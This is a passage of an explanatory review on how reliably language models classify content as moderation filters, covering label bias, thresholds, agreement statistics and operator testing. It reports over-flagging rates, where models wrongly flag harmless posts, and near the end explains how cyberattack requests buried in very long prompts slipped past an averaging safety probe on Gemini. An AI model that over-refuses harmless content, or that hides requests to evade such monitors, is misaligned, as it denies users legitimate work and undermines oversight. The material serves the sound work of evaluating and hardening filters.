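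The correction needs a neutral input. On the logic task, it raised the 0.6B model's accuracy only to 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied widely with the choice of placeholder. For content filters, a blank message isn't neutral, because "safe" is the correct label for it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that many filters confidently label a blank input "safe", and treats this as bias. Many filters also confidently answered "unsafe" when the input was just the word "unsafe", which is better evidence that they respond to the label word itself.

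Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, identified another reason the right answer may get a low score. A model divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower one, because few people write it that way. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic opening. For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions, but lowered it from 58% to 54% on a set of passages to complete.

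A label such as "harassment" could lose probability to words with similar meanings, such as "bullying" or "abuse". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) limits this loss to the total probability of everything outside the answer choices. If "acceptable" has 55%, "harassment" has 40% and everything else has 5%, "harassment" would lose even if it received the whole 5%. If "acceptable" has 40%, "harassment" has 30% and everything else has 30%, competing wordings could have changed the result.

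Multiple-choice questions are also subject to label bias. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and moved the correct answers to the same letter throughout an exam. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74% when the right answer was always C and 61% when it was always D. Its choices became much more even when the letters were removed and it was asked for the text of the answer, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters mattered more than the order of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that order mattered more than the letters on legal questions. Which matters more probably depends on the model and the questions.

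### Label bias in current models

Newer and larger models generally have less of this bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving the correct answers. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct answer | After five examples | Told to think step by step |
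|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues say models that reason at length before answering are "nearly immune", but they tested this on only two DeepSeek models. Their results also include large exceptions, such as GPT-5.2's difference of 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step prompting.

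Reasoning can also make position bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain themselves before choosing. The bias became much stronger in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. One likely reason for the difference is that exam questions have correct answers, which reasoning can help find. When a model chooses between two acceptable options, there may be no correct answer to find.

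Huang (2026), *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reports something similar in a study of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang varied the wording of questions about moral dilemmas. A model that approves of an action should answer "Yes" when asked whether it approves and "No" when asked whether it opposes it. Huang scored the bias from −1, for a model that says "No" to both, to 1, for a model that says "Yes" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. Huang also reversed the printed order of the options, and from this attributed −0.70 of the score to the word "No" and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last.

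Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42 when Huang replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" and varied what they meant. Other effects had hidden this bias in ordinary yes-or-no questions, where the model scored only −0.08. More reasoning reduced the bias to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position but not that of the answer word.

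The bias mattered most in dilemmas where a model rated the two courses of action about equally acceptable. We would expect this if the wording adds a similar amount to every margin, because a small shift can only change the sign of a margin close to zero. A new wording is therefore more likely to change a model's answer about bookends than about chairs, and more likely to change a filter's label for a borderline insult than for a death threat.

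Huang found that models could avoid the answer words altogether by stating their decisions in their own words, which a second model then recorded. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of these records. For sorting content, this would remove any bias toward a particular label word, though the first model could still misjudge the item.

Models are more prone to label bias when they can't reason first. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "might". They turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise set it to its lowest level. They scored each model by its accuracy on the questions whose answer was "Yes" or on those whose answer was "No", whichever was lower. Only nine models scored above 50%. Qwen3-0.6B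 again said "Yes" to almost everything.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 57% on this measure, but much of the shortfall came from negated questions. On questions such as "Is it true that...?", it was right 89% of the time when the inference was valid and 87% when it was not. Some negated questions were also ambiguous. People often use "Does it not follow that...?" to invite agreement, so "Yes" can mean the conclusion does follow. For the strongest models, this benchmark is better evidence of difficulty with negation than of a fixed preference for one answer.

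### From logic puzzles to content

Villuri and colleagues tested models with no more than 8 billion parameters on artificial puzzles in English, and they acknowledge that results could differ on real tasks with unreliable labels. Their puzzles also made a threshold easy to correct. Exactly half of the conclusions were valid, whereas nobody knows in advance what share of tomorrow's messages will be spam. Each answer was either right or wrong, but people disagree about whether some jokes are harassment, and moving the threshold can't settle that. The premises contained everything the model needed, while a real message often leaves out the history between the people involved.

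Misplaced thresholds occur outside logic. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) describes models that detect abnormalities in medical images. For one type of finding, the default threshold of 0.5 caught 99% of the cases that had it but correctly cleared only 11% of those that didn't. A threshold of 0.899 caught 74% and cleared 82%. For another finding, the best threshold was 0.072. If content categories vary in the same way, the correction for "spam" could be quite wrong for "harassment". Even one category may need different thresholds for different sources of text. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), the best threshold for detecting malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

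*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports that no tuned threshold could help with the Gemma and Llama models it used as checkers, because their scores were so close to one extreme or the other. Asking models to state their confidence doesn't avoid this problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), which studied detectors of unsafe content and false statements, found that the scores of the answer tokens worked better than confidence levels the models wrote out. On several datasets, the written levels caught nothing when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items. Reasoning before answering improved the detectors' overall accuracy but could make them miss more at such strict settings.

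Poor labels also don't by themselves show that the threshold is at fault. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Laya found only 6.1% of the positive cases in a hate speech dataset, although 72.3% of the posts it flagged were correct. These percentages could mean either that Laya ranked the posts well but used too strict a threshold, or that it recognised only the most obvious cases.

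When a new threshold raises the score, the gain may reflect faults in the labels used to fit it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a model called Jev as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems on 31 benchmarks. Its median AUC was 0.905, but it raised too few alarms. Fitting a threshold to ten labelled items per benchmark increased its median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79. Nearly all of the improvement came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On those with validated labels, the default threshold of 0.5 did slightly better than the fitted one.

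## How accurately and consistently models sort content

Even a filter with a well-placed threshold can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If 1% of 100,000 posts break a rule, a filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 900 of the 1,000 posts that break the rule and 1,980 of the 99,000 that don't. Only 900 of its 2,880 flags, or about 31%, are right.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags:

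$$\text{precision}=\frac{900}{900+1980}\approx 0.31,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{900}{900+100}=0.90$$

F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.46 here.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. On a test set of 1,000 posts that break the rule and 1,000 that don't, the same filter would make 900 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. Accuracy is even less informative, because a program that never flagged anything would label 99% of the 100,000 posts correctly, compared with 97.9% for the filter.

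A program can give the same wrong answers on every run, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. We need separate measurements of how often a model agrees with human labels, with other models and with its own earlier answers. We also need to know how often people agree with one another, because a model can hardly match labels that people dispute.

### Agreement with human labels on real posts

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that none of the three was an expert moderator.

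Researchers judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts unsafe, and 83.7% of another 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already given a warning label. The table shows how well four models did with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt.

| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Precision, posts Bluesky had labelled | Recall, posts Bluesky had labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
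| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

On random posts, between 45% and 69% of the models' flags were wrong. Precision should fall when so few posts are unsafe, but recall also fell, which rarity alone can't explain. The posts that Bluesky had already labelled were probably more blatant. Bluesky's own recall on those posts was 1.00 only because they were the ones it had labelled. The random sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so a single post changes recall by three or four percentage points, and small differences between the models mean little.

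The models also did well on posts they were not supposed to flag. None of the four flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the written policy with examples of Bluesky's past decisions. Ten typical examples of each label generally worked better than the ten most similar to the new post. With the similar examples, the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". One likely reason is that nearly all the examples were posts Bluesky had labelled, so a harmless post appeared alongside dozens of similar ones marked as violations.

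### Choosing among 690 categories

Sorting texts by topic can involve hundreds of labels instead of two. Kamen (2025), in *Order from Chaos*, gave ten models 8,660 texts from news collections and a list of 690 categories that the online advertising industry uses. The list has four levels, from broad topics to narrow ones. Experts had assigned each text about four categories, while the models averaged between 5 and 10.5.

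The models' accuracies in the results table average 50%. The abstract gives the average as 34%, which seems to be a mistake. The best model's accuracy, 0.55, is 34% higher than the worst model's, 0.41, and the same calculation produces the figures the abstract gives as averages for precision, recall and F1.

Another problem is that the table reports higher accuracy than precision for all ten models, which is impossible. Kamen defines accuracy as the number of categories that both the model and the experts chose, divided by the number that either chose. Precision divides the same number by the number the model chose, so it can't be lower than accuracy.

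The average precision of 43% and recall of 73% are more informative. A model would get about these scores if it gave an article seven categories, including three of the four that the experts gave it. Its precision would be 3/7, or 43%, and its recall 3/4, or 75%. Its accuracy by Kamen's definition would be 3/8, or 38%, so the figure in the abstract may be close to the truth by coincidence.

The models found most of the experts' categories but added several others. Llama 3.3 70B, which assigned the most categories, had the highest recall, at 87%, but a precision of only 40%. Some of the additions may be reasonable, because the list of categories is so long. If the experts filed an article about Wimbledon under "tennis" and a model chose both "tennis" and "sports", the second label would count as an error. Kamen doesn't report how often two experts chose the same categories, so we can't tell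 how close the models came to human performance. We also can't infer much from these scores about how the same models would do with only "spam" and "not spam" to choose from.

### How far people agree

Raw agreement between human labellers can look high simply because most posts are harmless. If two people each flag 3 posts out of 100 but never the same ones, they still agree on the other 94. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

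$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both people flagged the same number of posts at random. In this example, p_o is 0.94 and p_e is 0.97² + 0.03², or about 0.942, so kappa is about −0.03. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The two labellers in Majumdar and colleagues' study agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81. But a quarter of their posts came from verified organisations and contained nothing unsafe, so many of the decisions were easy. Two of the researchers later reviewed posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had labelled differently. For each post, they decided whether one model's label was better, both were acceptable or neither was. Their kappa was only 0.27. We can't compare the two figures directly, because the second task had four possible answers and included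 only disputed posts. Still, people seem to find it hard to agree about posts that the models label differently.

People also disagree more when abuse is indirect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, describes ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset that consists mostly of indirect abuse. Its human labellers agreed only moderately about which statements were harmful. Another study in the survey found that people who strongly tend to put themselves down labelled more messages as harmful. Texts that people disagree about are also difficult for models, according to *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language* (2025).

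### Identical sentences, different systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. They built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and sometimes a call for harm. Because every group appeared with every phrase, any difference between a system's average scores for two groups must come from which group was named.

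The systems were dedicated filters from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Each gave a score from 0 to 1. The average for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's filter. Their scores were closest for severe slurs and further apart for other groups. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 to 0.94.

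Two systems can score the same content differently and still reach the same verdict, because their thresholds also differ. OpenAI's filter appeared to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.63. In the general models, the threshold also varied with the group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for Christians and over 0.6 for slurs against Black people, although the model often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Adjusting one threshold per model would therefore not remove all the disagreement.

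These sentences are much simpler than real posts, and developers have since released newer versions of most of the models. On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had an agreement of 0.78 on AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less affected when one label is much more common than the others. Agreement was higher on the other posts.

*xList-Hate* (2026) takes disagreement between models as a sign that prompted models don't apply "a single, stable notion of hate speech". The disagreement does show that the models don't all apply the same standard, but each could still apply its own consistently. Testing whether a model's standard is stable requires comparing its answers with its own earlier ones.

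### The same model, asked again

Repeating a test usually changes a model's overall score very little. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports five runs of each of 45 configurations, most of them at temperature 0, meaning without random sampling. The standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. However, a model could make the same number of mistakes on different posts each time, so a steady score is only indirect evidence that the model labels each post the same way.

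When a model chooses its output partly at random, individual labels can vary quite a lot between runs. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) describes a task in which models repeatedly labelled unhelpful patterns of thought, and measures agreement with a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. GPT-4's agreement with itself was 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and slightly lower at 0.7. GPT-4o's was about 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.7. Each text could have several labels, which gave the models more ways to differ from their earlier answers.

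Changing the prompt can have larger effects. Kath and colleagues report that one model could rate the same indirectly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's hate speech labels differed substantially depending on the personality type assigned in the prompt.

In Majumdar and colleagues' experiment, 95% to 96% of a model's labels stayed the same when the prompt contained more or less of Bluesky's policy. When most posts are harmless, though, even a few changed labels can greatly affect how many posts are flagged. If a model flags 8 posts out of 100 under a short policy and only 4 of those 8 under a longer one, 96% of its labels are unchanged, but it flags half as many posts. In the experiment, the detailed rules roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and improved F1 by up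 to 25%.

### Over-flagging and under-flagging

Models trained to follow instructions tend to miss abuse, while models trained on human preferences tend to flag too much, according to Help Net Security's April 2026 article *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. The article covered a survey by Kath and colleagues, which took the claim from a 2025 study by Zhang. That study found that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML flagged too little, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 flagged too much. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, but the article didn't name them, so readers could easily have assumed the finding applied to current models.

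Newer results don't support a general rule. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models on about 1,400 items from seven datasets, half of them harmful.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
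| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were both trained on preferences between answers, yet Llama flagged almost everything and OLMo missed more than half of the harmful items. The two GPT models also missed more than they wrongly flagged, the opposite of what the claim predicts. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in step-by-step reasoning wrongly flagged only 16.5% of the harmless items and missed 20.8% of the harmful ones. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) likewise conclude that safety training alone isn't the best explanation for differences between models.

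Some of these errors come from the form of the question. The models answered "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it alone. When Hu rephrased the policy for four models on three of the datasets, the main direction of error stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations. Swapping the letters reversed the direction in four combinations, all involving Gemma 2 or OLMo 2. So OLMo 2's 54% may partly reflect a preference for one letter.

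These percentages also don't show how often a model's flags would be correct on a real platform, where harmful posts are usually rarer than in this balanced set. GPT-4.1 mini was right about 85% of the time on the set. If it made errors at the same rates on 100,000 posts of which 1% were harmful, it would correctly flag about 750 posts and wrongly flag about 5,640, so only about 12% of the flagged posts would be harmful. The actual share would probably be higher, because the datasets include harmless items that people wrote to look harmful.

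Models trained as safety filters also err in different directions. In Hu's tests, four of them raised fewer false alarms on average than the general models did, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, so it may have applied that policy correctly to many of the items it missed. A newer Llama Guard flagged too much instead. It flagged 11.5% of random Bluesky posts, and only 9% of those flags were right. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt raised that share to 16%, still well below the 30% of the general model it came from.

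### Misreading a post and drawing a different line

A model and a moderator may label a post differently because one of them misread it, as when a model flags "I could murder a sandwich" as a threat. They may also both understand the post but interpret the rule differently. If both recognise a joke but only the moderator treats jokes as exempt, improving the model's grasp of language wouldn't change its label. The platform would need to make its rule clearer.

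To find out why the models disagreed on Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues asked them to justify their labels and cite the parts of the policy they relied on. The rank correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 cited each rule was 0.82 when they agreed on a label and 0.58 when they disagreed. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Both models accurately described one crude insult that mentioned Christ, but Gemma chose "intolerance" because of the religious target and Qwen chose "rude" because of the language.

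When Gemma called a post "sexual" and Qwen called it "porn", the two human reviewers preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. But they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time when the choice was between "rude" and "safe". The models' explanations for their labels are useful clues, but Help Net Security notes that a model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its decision.

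### Indirect hate, sarcasm and slurs

Models often seem to misclassify posts whose words are a poor guide to their meaning. One ToxiGen statement in Hu's collection says that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, and OLMo 2 did not flag it. In another, somebody describes coming out to their parents as both hard and freeing, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B flagged it. We would expect both mistakes from models that react to particular words.

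Models can sometimes pick up the relevant clues in implicitly abusive sentences even when they label those sentences badly. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, used advanced models to extract linguistic features from sentences, then trained separate classifiers on those features. The classifiers came close to human performance. Evidence on indirect hate is still limited. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, describes a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, only 30.4% of which fully addressed indirect hate.

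The words alone may not show whether a remark is sarcastic. Kath and colleagues give the example "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. In one study they describe, a classifier that also used the sound of the voice was right 92% of the time, compared with 86% and 88% for two that used only the words. In written posts, earlier messages can provide similar clues. Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without the surrounding conversation, so a sarcastic reply could have misled their human labellers as well as the models.

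To handle quoted and reclaimed slurs, a model has to recognise when somebody is repeating an insult to report it or using a word about their own group, and the platform has to decide whether to allow this. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that combined a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slurs were about Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's filter gave 0.02 to 0.14. Both systems may have read the sentences correctly but applied different rules, with one treating a slur as hateful in any context and the other judging the sentence as a whole. Because the sentences had no identifiable speaker, the test couldn't show whether a model recognises reclaimed use.

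The same study included praise for hateful groups. Mistral's filter scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them an average of 0.03. Such sentences would break a rule against promoting hate groups but not one against insulting people.

### Dialects and languages

Information about who is speaking can change a label even when the message stays the same. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to English texts, either by stating it or through features such as dialect. This sometimes flipped the hate speech labels that four models gave. Labels flipped more often for some ethnicities than for others, and larger models were more robust. If the rule concerns only what somebody said, at least one of the two labels must be wrong. But if a text contains a slur that the speaker's own group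 has reclaimed, the speaker's identity is relevant and could justify a different label. We therefore have to separate these cases before treating a count of flips as a measure of bias.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages. *HateDay* (2024) reports that publicly available hate speech detectors did much worse on a random sample of tweets than on standard academic test sets, especially in non-European languages. The sample contained 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Newer models may do better, but a high score on an English test set isn't evidence that they do.

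## Whether a filter can be relied on without knowing what it represents

A filter can work well without anything we would ordinarily call a concept. So even if the token-likelihood view is right and a language model has no category of spam, platforms may still be able to trust it to filter spam.

Older spam filters often did little more than count words. Such a filter records how often each word appears in messages that people have marked as spam and in messages that they haven't. For a new message, it starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio per word:

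$$\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}{P(\text{not spam}\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)}=\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{not spam})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{not spam})}$$

Suppose spam and ordinary mail are equally common. "Cruise" is ten times as frequent in spam, "free" is four times as frequent in spam, and "invoice" is five times as frequent in ordinary mail. A message with "free" and "cruise" then has odds of 10 × 4 = 40 to 1 of being spam, and adding "invoice" lowers them to 8 to 1. The whole filter is a table of word frequencies, yet filters like this kept a great deal of spam out of people's inboxes. (By the thermostat standard, the final score might even represent spam, since it carries information about spam, the filter uses it, and it can be wrong. If so, representing a category is a very modest achievement.)

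### Judging a filter by its results

On the performance-only view, we should judge a classifier by its test results, whatever goes on inside it. Employers already judge human moderators this way. A supervisor checks a sample of a moderator's decisions without asking how the moderator's brain represents harassment.

Simple statistics also support this view. Suppose an operator draws 300 harmless posts at random from a platform, and the filter flags none of them. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% or more of harmless posts, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the operator has good evidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%. The calculation is the same for a word-count filter, a language model and a person, so the evidence would be just as good if the filter turned out to have no concepts.

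Claims about a model's internals are often less certain than a result like this. Wang and colleagues' probes seemed to detect malicious intent in hidden states, but tests on harmless rewrites showed that the probes were mostly responding to phrasing. An operator who trusted the filter because of those probes would have had weaker evidence than one who checked the filter on 300 posts.

### When the content changes

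However, the calculation assumes that the test posts are a random sample of the posts the filter will judge. A sample from March supports conclusions about similar posts, but these may not hold for posts in another language, on a new topic or judged under a revised rule.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that failed after this kind of change. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, were trying to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini models. One of their probes scored every token and averaged the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of attacks in short prompts, but 99% when the researchers placed attack requests among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary computer code.

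We can predict this failure from how the probe works. Suppose an attack request is 20 tokens long, each of its tokens scores 4, and every other token in the prompt scores −0.5. (These numbers are invented.) In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (20 × 4 − 80 × 0.5)/100 = 0.4, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the other tokens bring the average down to almost exactly −0.5, so the probe doesn't flag it.

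Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but can create another, because a very long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one high-scoring token. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging scores over stretches of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The probe they chose for further tests missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although its training data included only short prompts.

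Someone who holds the performance-only view can rightly reply that the researchers found the failure by testing, and that operators should test on long prompts too. But an operator can't test a filter on posts that nobody has written yet. CyberWell (2026), a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes posts that use a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because the words sound alike. No test set from before this usage began would have included it. A word-count filter would have treated the emoji as harmless until people had labelled enough posts containing it. A model that used the rest of the post to work out what the emoji meant might have done better.

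The comparison with human moderators is also weaker here. When a moderator has judged English threats well, we expect her to recognise a threat about a topic that wasn't in her training, because we know roughly what people take a threat to be. We can't assume that a model with the same test score will generalise the same way. So test results can be enough to justify using a filter on content like the test sample, but relying on it for other content requires some idea of what it responds to. Operators can learn part of this without examining the model's internals, by changing posts in chosen ways and checking how the labels change.

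### A represented category that differs from the policy's

A category found inside a model may not be the one the operator wants. For example, a model could have an internal state that reliably tracks harassment in the everyday sense, while a platform's rule exempts harsh criticism of politicians. A filter using that state would consistently flag angry posts to ministers that the rule allows, and it would flag more of them as it got better at detecting everyday harassment.

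Classifiers that learn only from labelled examples are especially prone to this problem. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the examples include no criticism of politicians, several rules fit them equally well, and the classifier may learn the wrong one. Testing it on similar examples wouldn't reveal the mistake.

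The categories may also stop matching after training if a platform changes its rule, because a classifier of this kind keeps applying the old one until somebody retrains it. Putting the new rule in a model's prompt is quicker, but Casanova and colleagues found that supplying a definition often didn't change a model's concept of toxicity enough.

### What an operator can do

Since neither a test score nor evidence about internals is enough, an operator needs several checks that catch different mistakes. The most basic is to have people label a random sample of posts from the platform where the filter will work, because published test sets often contain more blatant violations. The sample must include posts the filter let through. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, the filter passed 97,120, of which 100 were violations. Someone who reread a random 1,000 of those passed posts would find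 only about one violation, so measuring misses takes far more labelling than measuring false alarms. Labelling extra posts that scored just below the threshold can help, as long as the operator corrects for their over-representation when estimating total misses.

Pairs of posts that differ only in the decisive feature can reveal that a filter relies on surface cues. "I'll break your legs on Saturday" and "I'll break your record on Saturday" should get different labels. If the filter labels both as threats, it may be reacting to "I'll break your". The operator can test for the opposite error by rewording a post without changing anything relevant, or rephrasing the question to the model, and checking that the label stays the same.

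The operator should also set the threshold locally, using posts from the platform, since a model's scores may all be too high or too low. Choosing a threshold also means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here e_i is the error rate on one kind of prompt and w_i is its weight. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Ordinary prompts got the largest weight because real attacks are very rare, so even a low false-alarm rate would affect many innocent users.

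Suppose one threshold wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary posts and misses 15% of violations, while a lower one wrongly flags 1% and misses 8%. If wrongful flags have a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5, the weighted average errors are 1.5% and 1.6%, so the first threshold is slightly better. With equal weights, the averages are 7.6% and 4.5%, so the second is clearly better. The choice of threshold therefore depends on the weights, and no fact about the model determines which weights are right.

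An operator can set two thresholds instead of one. The filter then passes posts that score below the lower threshold, removes those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a person or a more expensive model. This helps with borderline cases, where small changes in wording are most likely to change the label. The main drawback is the labour. If 8% of 100,000 posts were uncertain and each took 30 seconds to review, people would need about 67 hours to review them all. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on moderation and human rights, adds that human review is often psychologically harmful.

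Appeals can correct wrongful removals, especially when only the author knows the missing information. Nobody appeals against a post staying up, so a platform needs reports from other users as well as its own samples to find posts the filter missed.

Operators have to repeat these tests because the content or the filter may change. Help Net Security notes that toxicity scores from the same online service have varied considerably between evaluations. To tell which has changed, an operator can test the filter each month on both a fixed set of posts and a new sample. If the results on the fixed set change, the filter has changed. If only the results on the new posts get worse, the content has probably changed. People trying to evade a filter will look for whatever its tests didn't cover, so it will usually miss more of their posts than the tests suggest.

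### One post, from screening to appeal

Suppose a forum for amateur sport bans threats but exempts obvious jokes, and somebody posts, "Great refereeing. I know where you park, so bring a helmet on Saturday." A small classifier scores every post from 0 to 1. The forum publishes posts below 0.1 and removes those above 0.95. This one scores 0.6, so a larger model checks it against the written rule. The model labels it a threat, but only by a small margin, and the label changes when the software rephrases the question, so the software sends the post to a moderator.

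The moderator finds nothing in the thread to suggest a joke and removes the post. She tells the author which rule it broke and that an automated system had flagged it. The author appeals and explains that the referee is his brother, who had been hit on the head by a ball the previous week. The brother confirms this, and a second moderator restores the post. The forum adds it to its labelled examples, together with a version that the rule still forbids, in which the referee is a stranger who has asked the author to stop contacting him.

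A better internal category of threats might not have helped here, because the text that both models read didn't include what made the post a joke. The system also depended on the first classifier's score. If that score had been 0.05, the forum would have published the post without anyone looking at it, even if the author had meant it as a threat. The forum would then have found the threat only if somebody reported it or it turned up in a random sample.

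### Prompted models, policy readers and hidden-state classifiers

In this example, an operator could prompt a general model, use a model trained to apply written policies, or train a classifier (a probe) on a model's hidden states. Kramár and colleagues tested the first and third options on the same prompts. The table gives error rates for two prompted Gemini models, the probe that averages over short stretches of the prompt, and the probe that averages over the whole prompt.

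| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | Short-stretch probe | Whole-prompt probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
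| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 63.3% |

The short-stretch probe wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did, but it missed about twice as many attacks that developed over a conversation. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so prompting a general model doesn't guarantee that a filter will work on longer text either.

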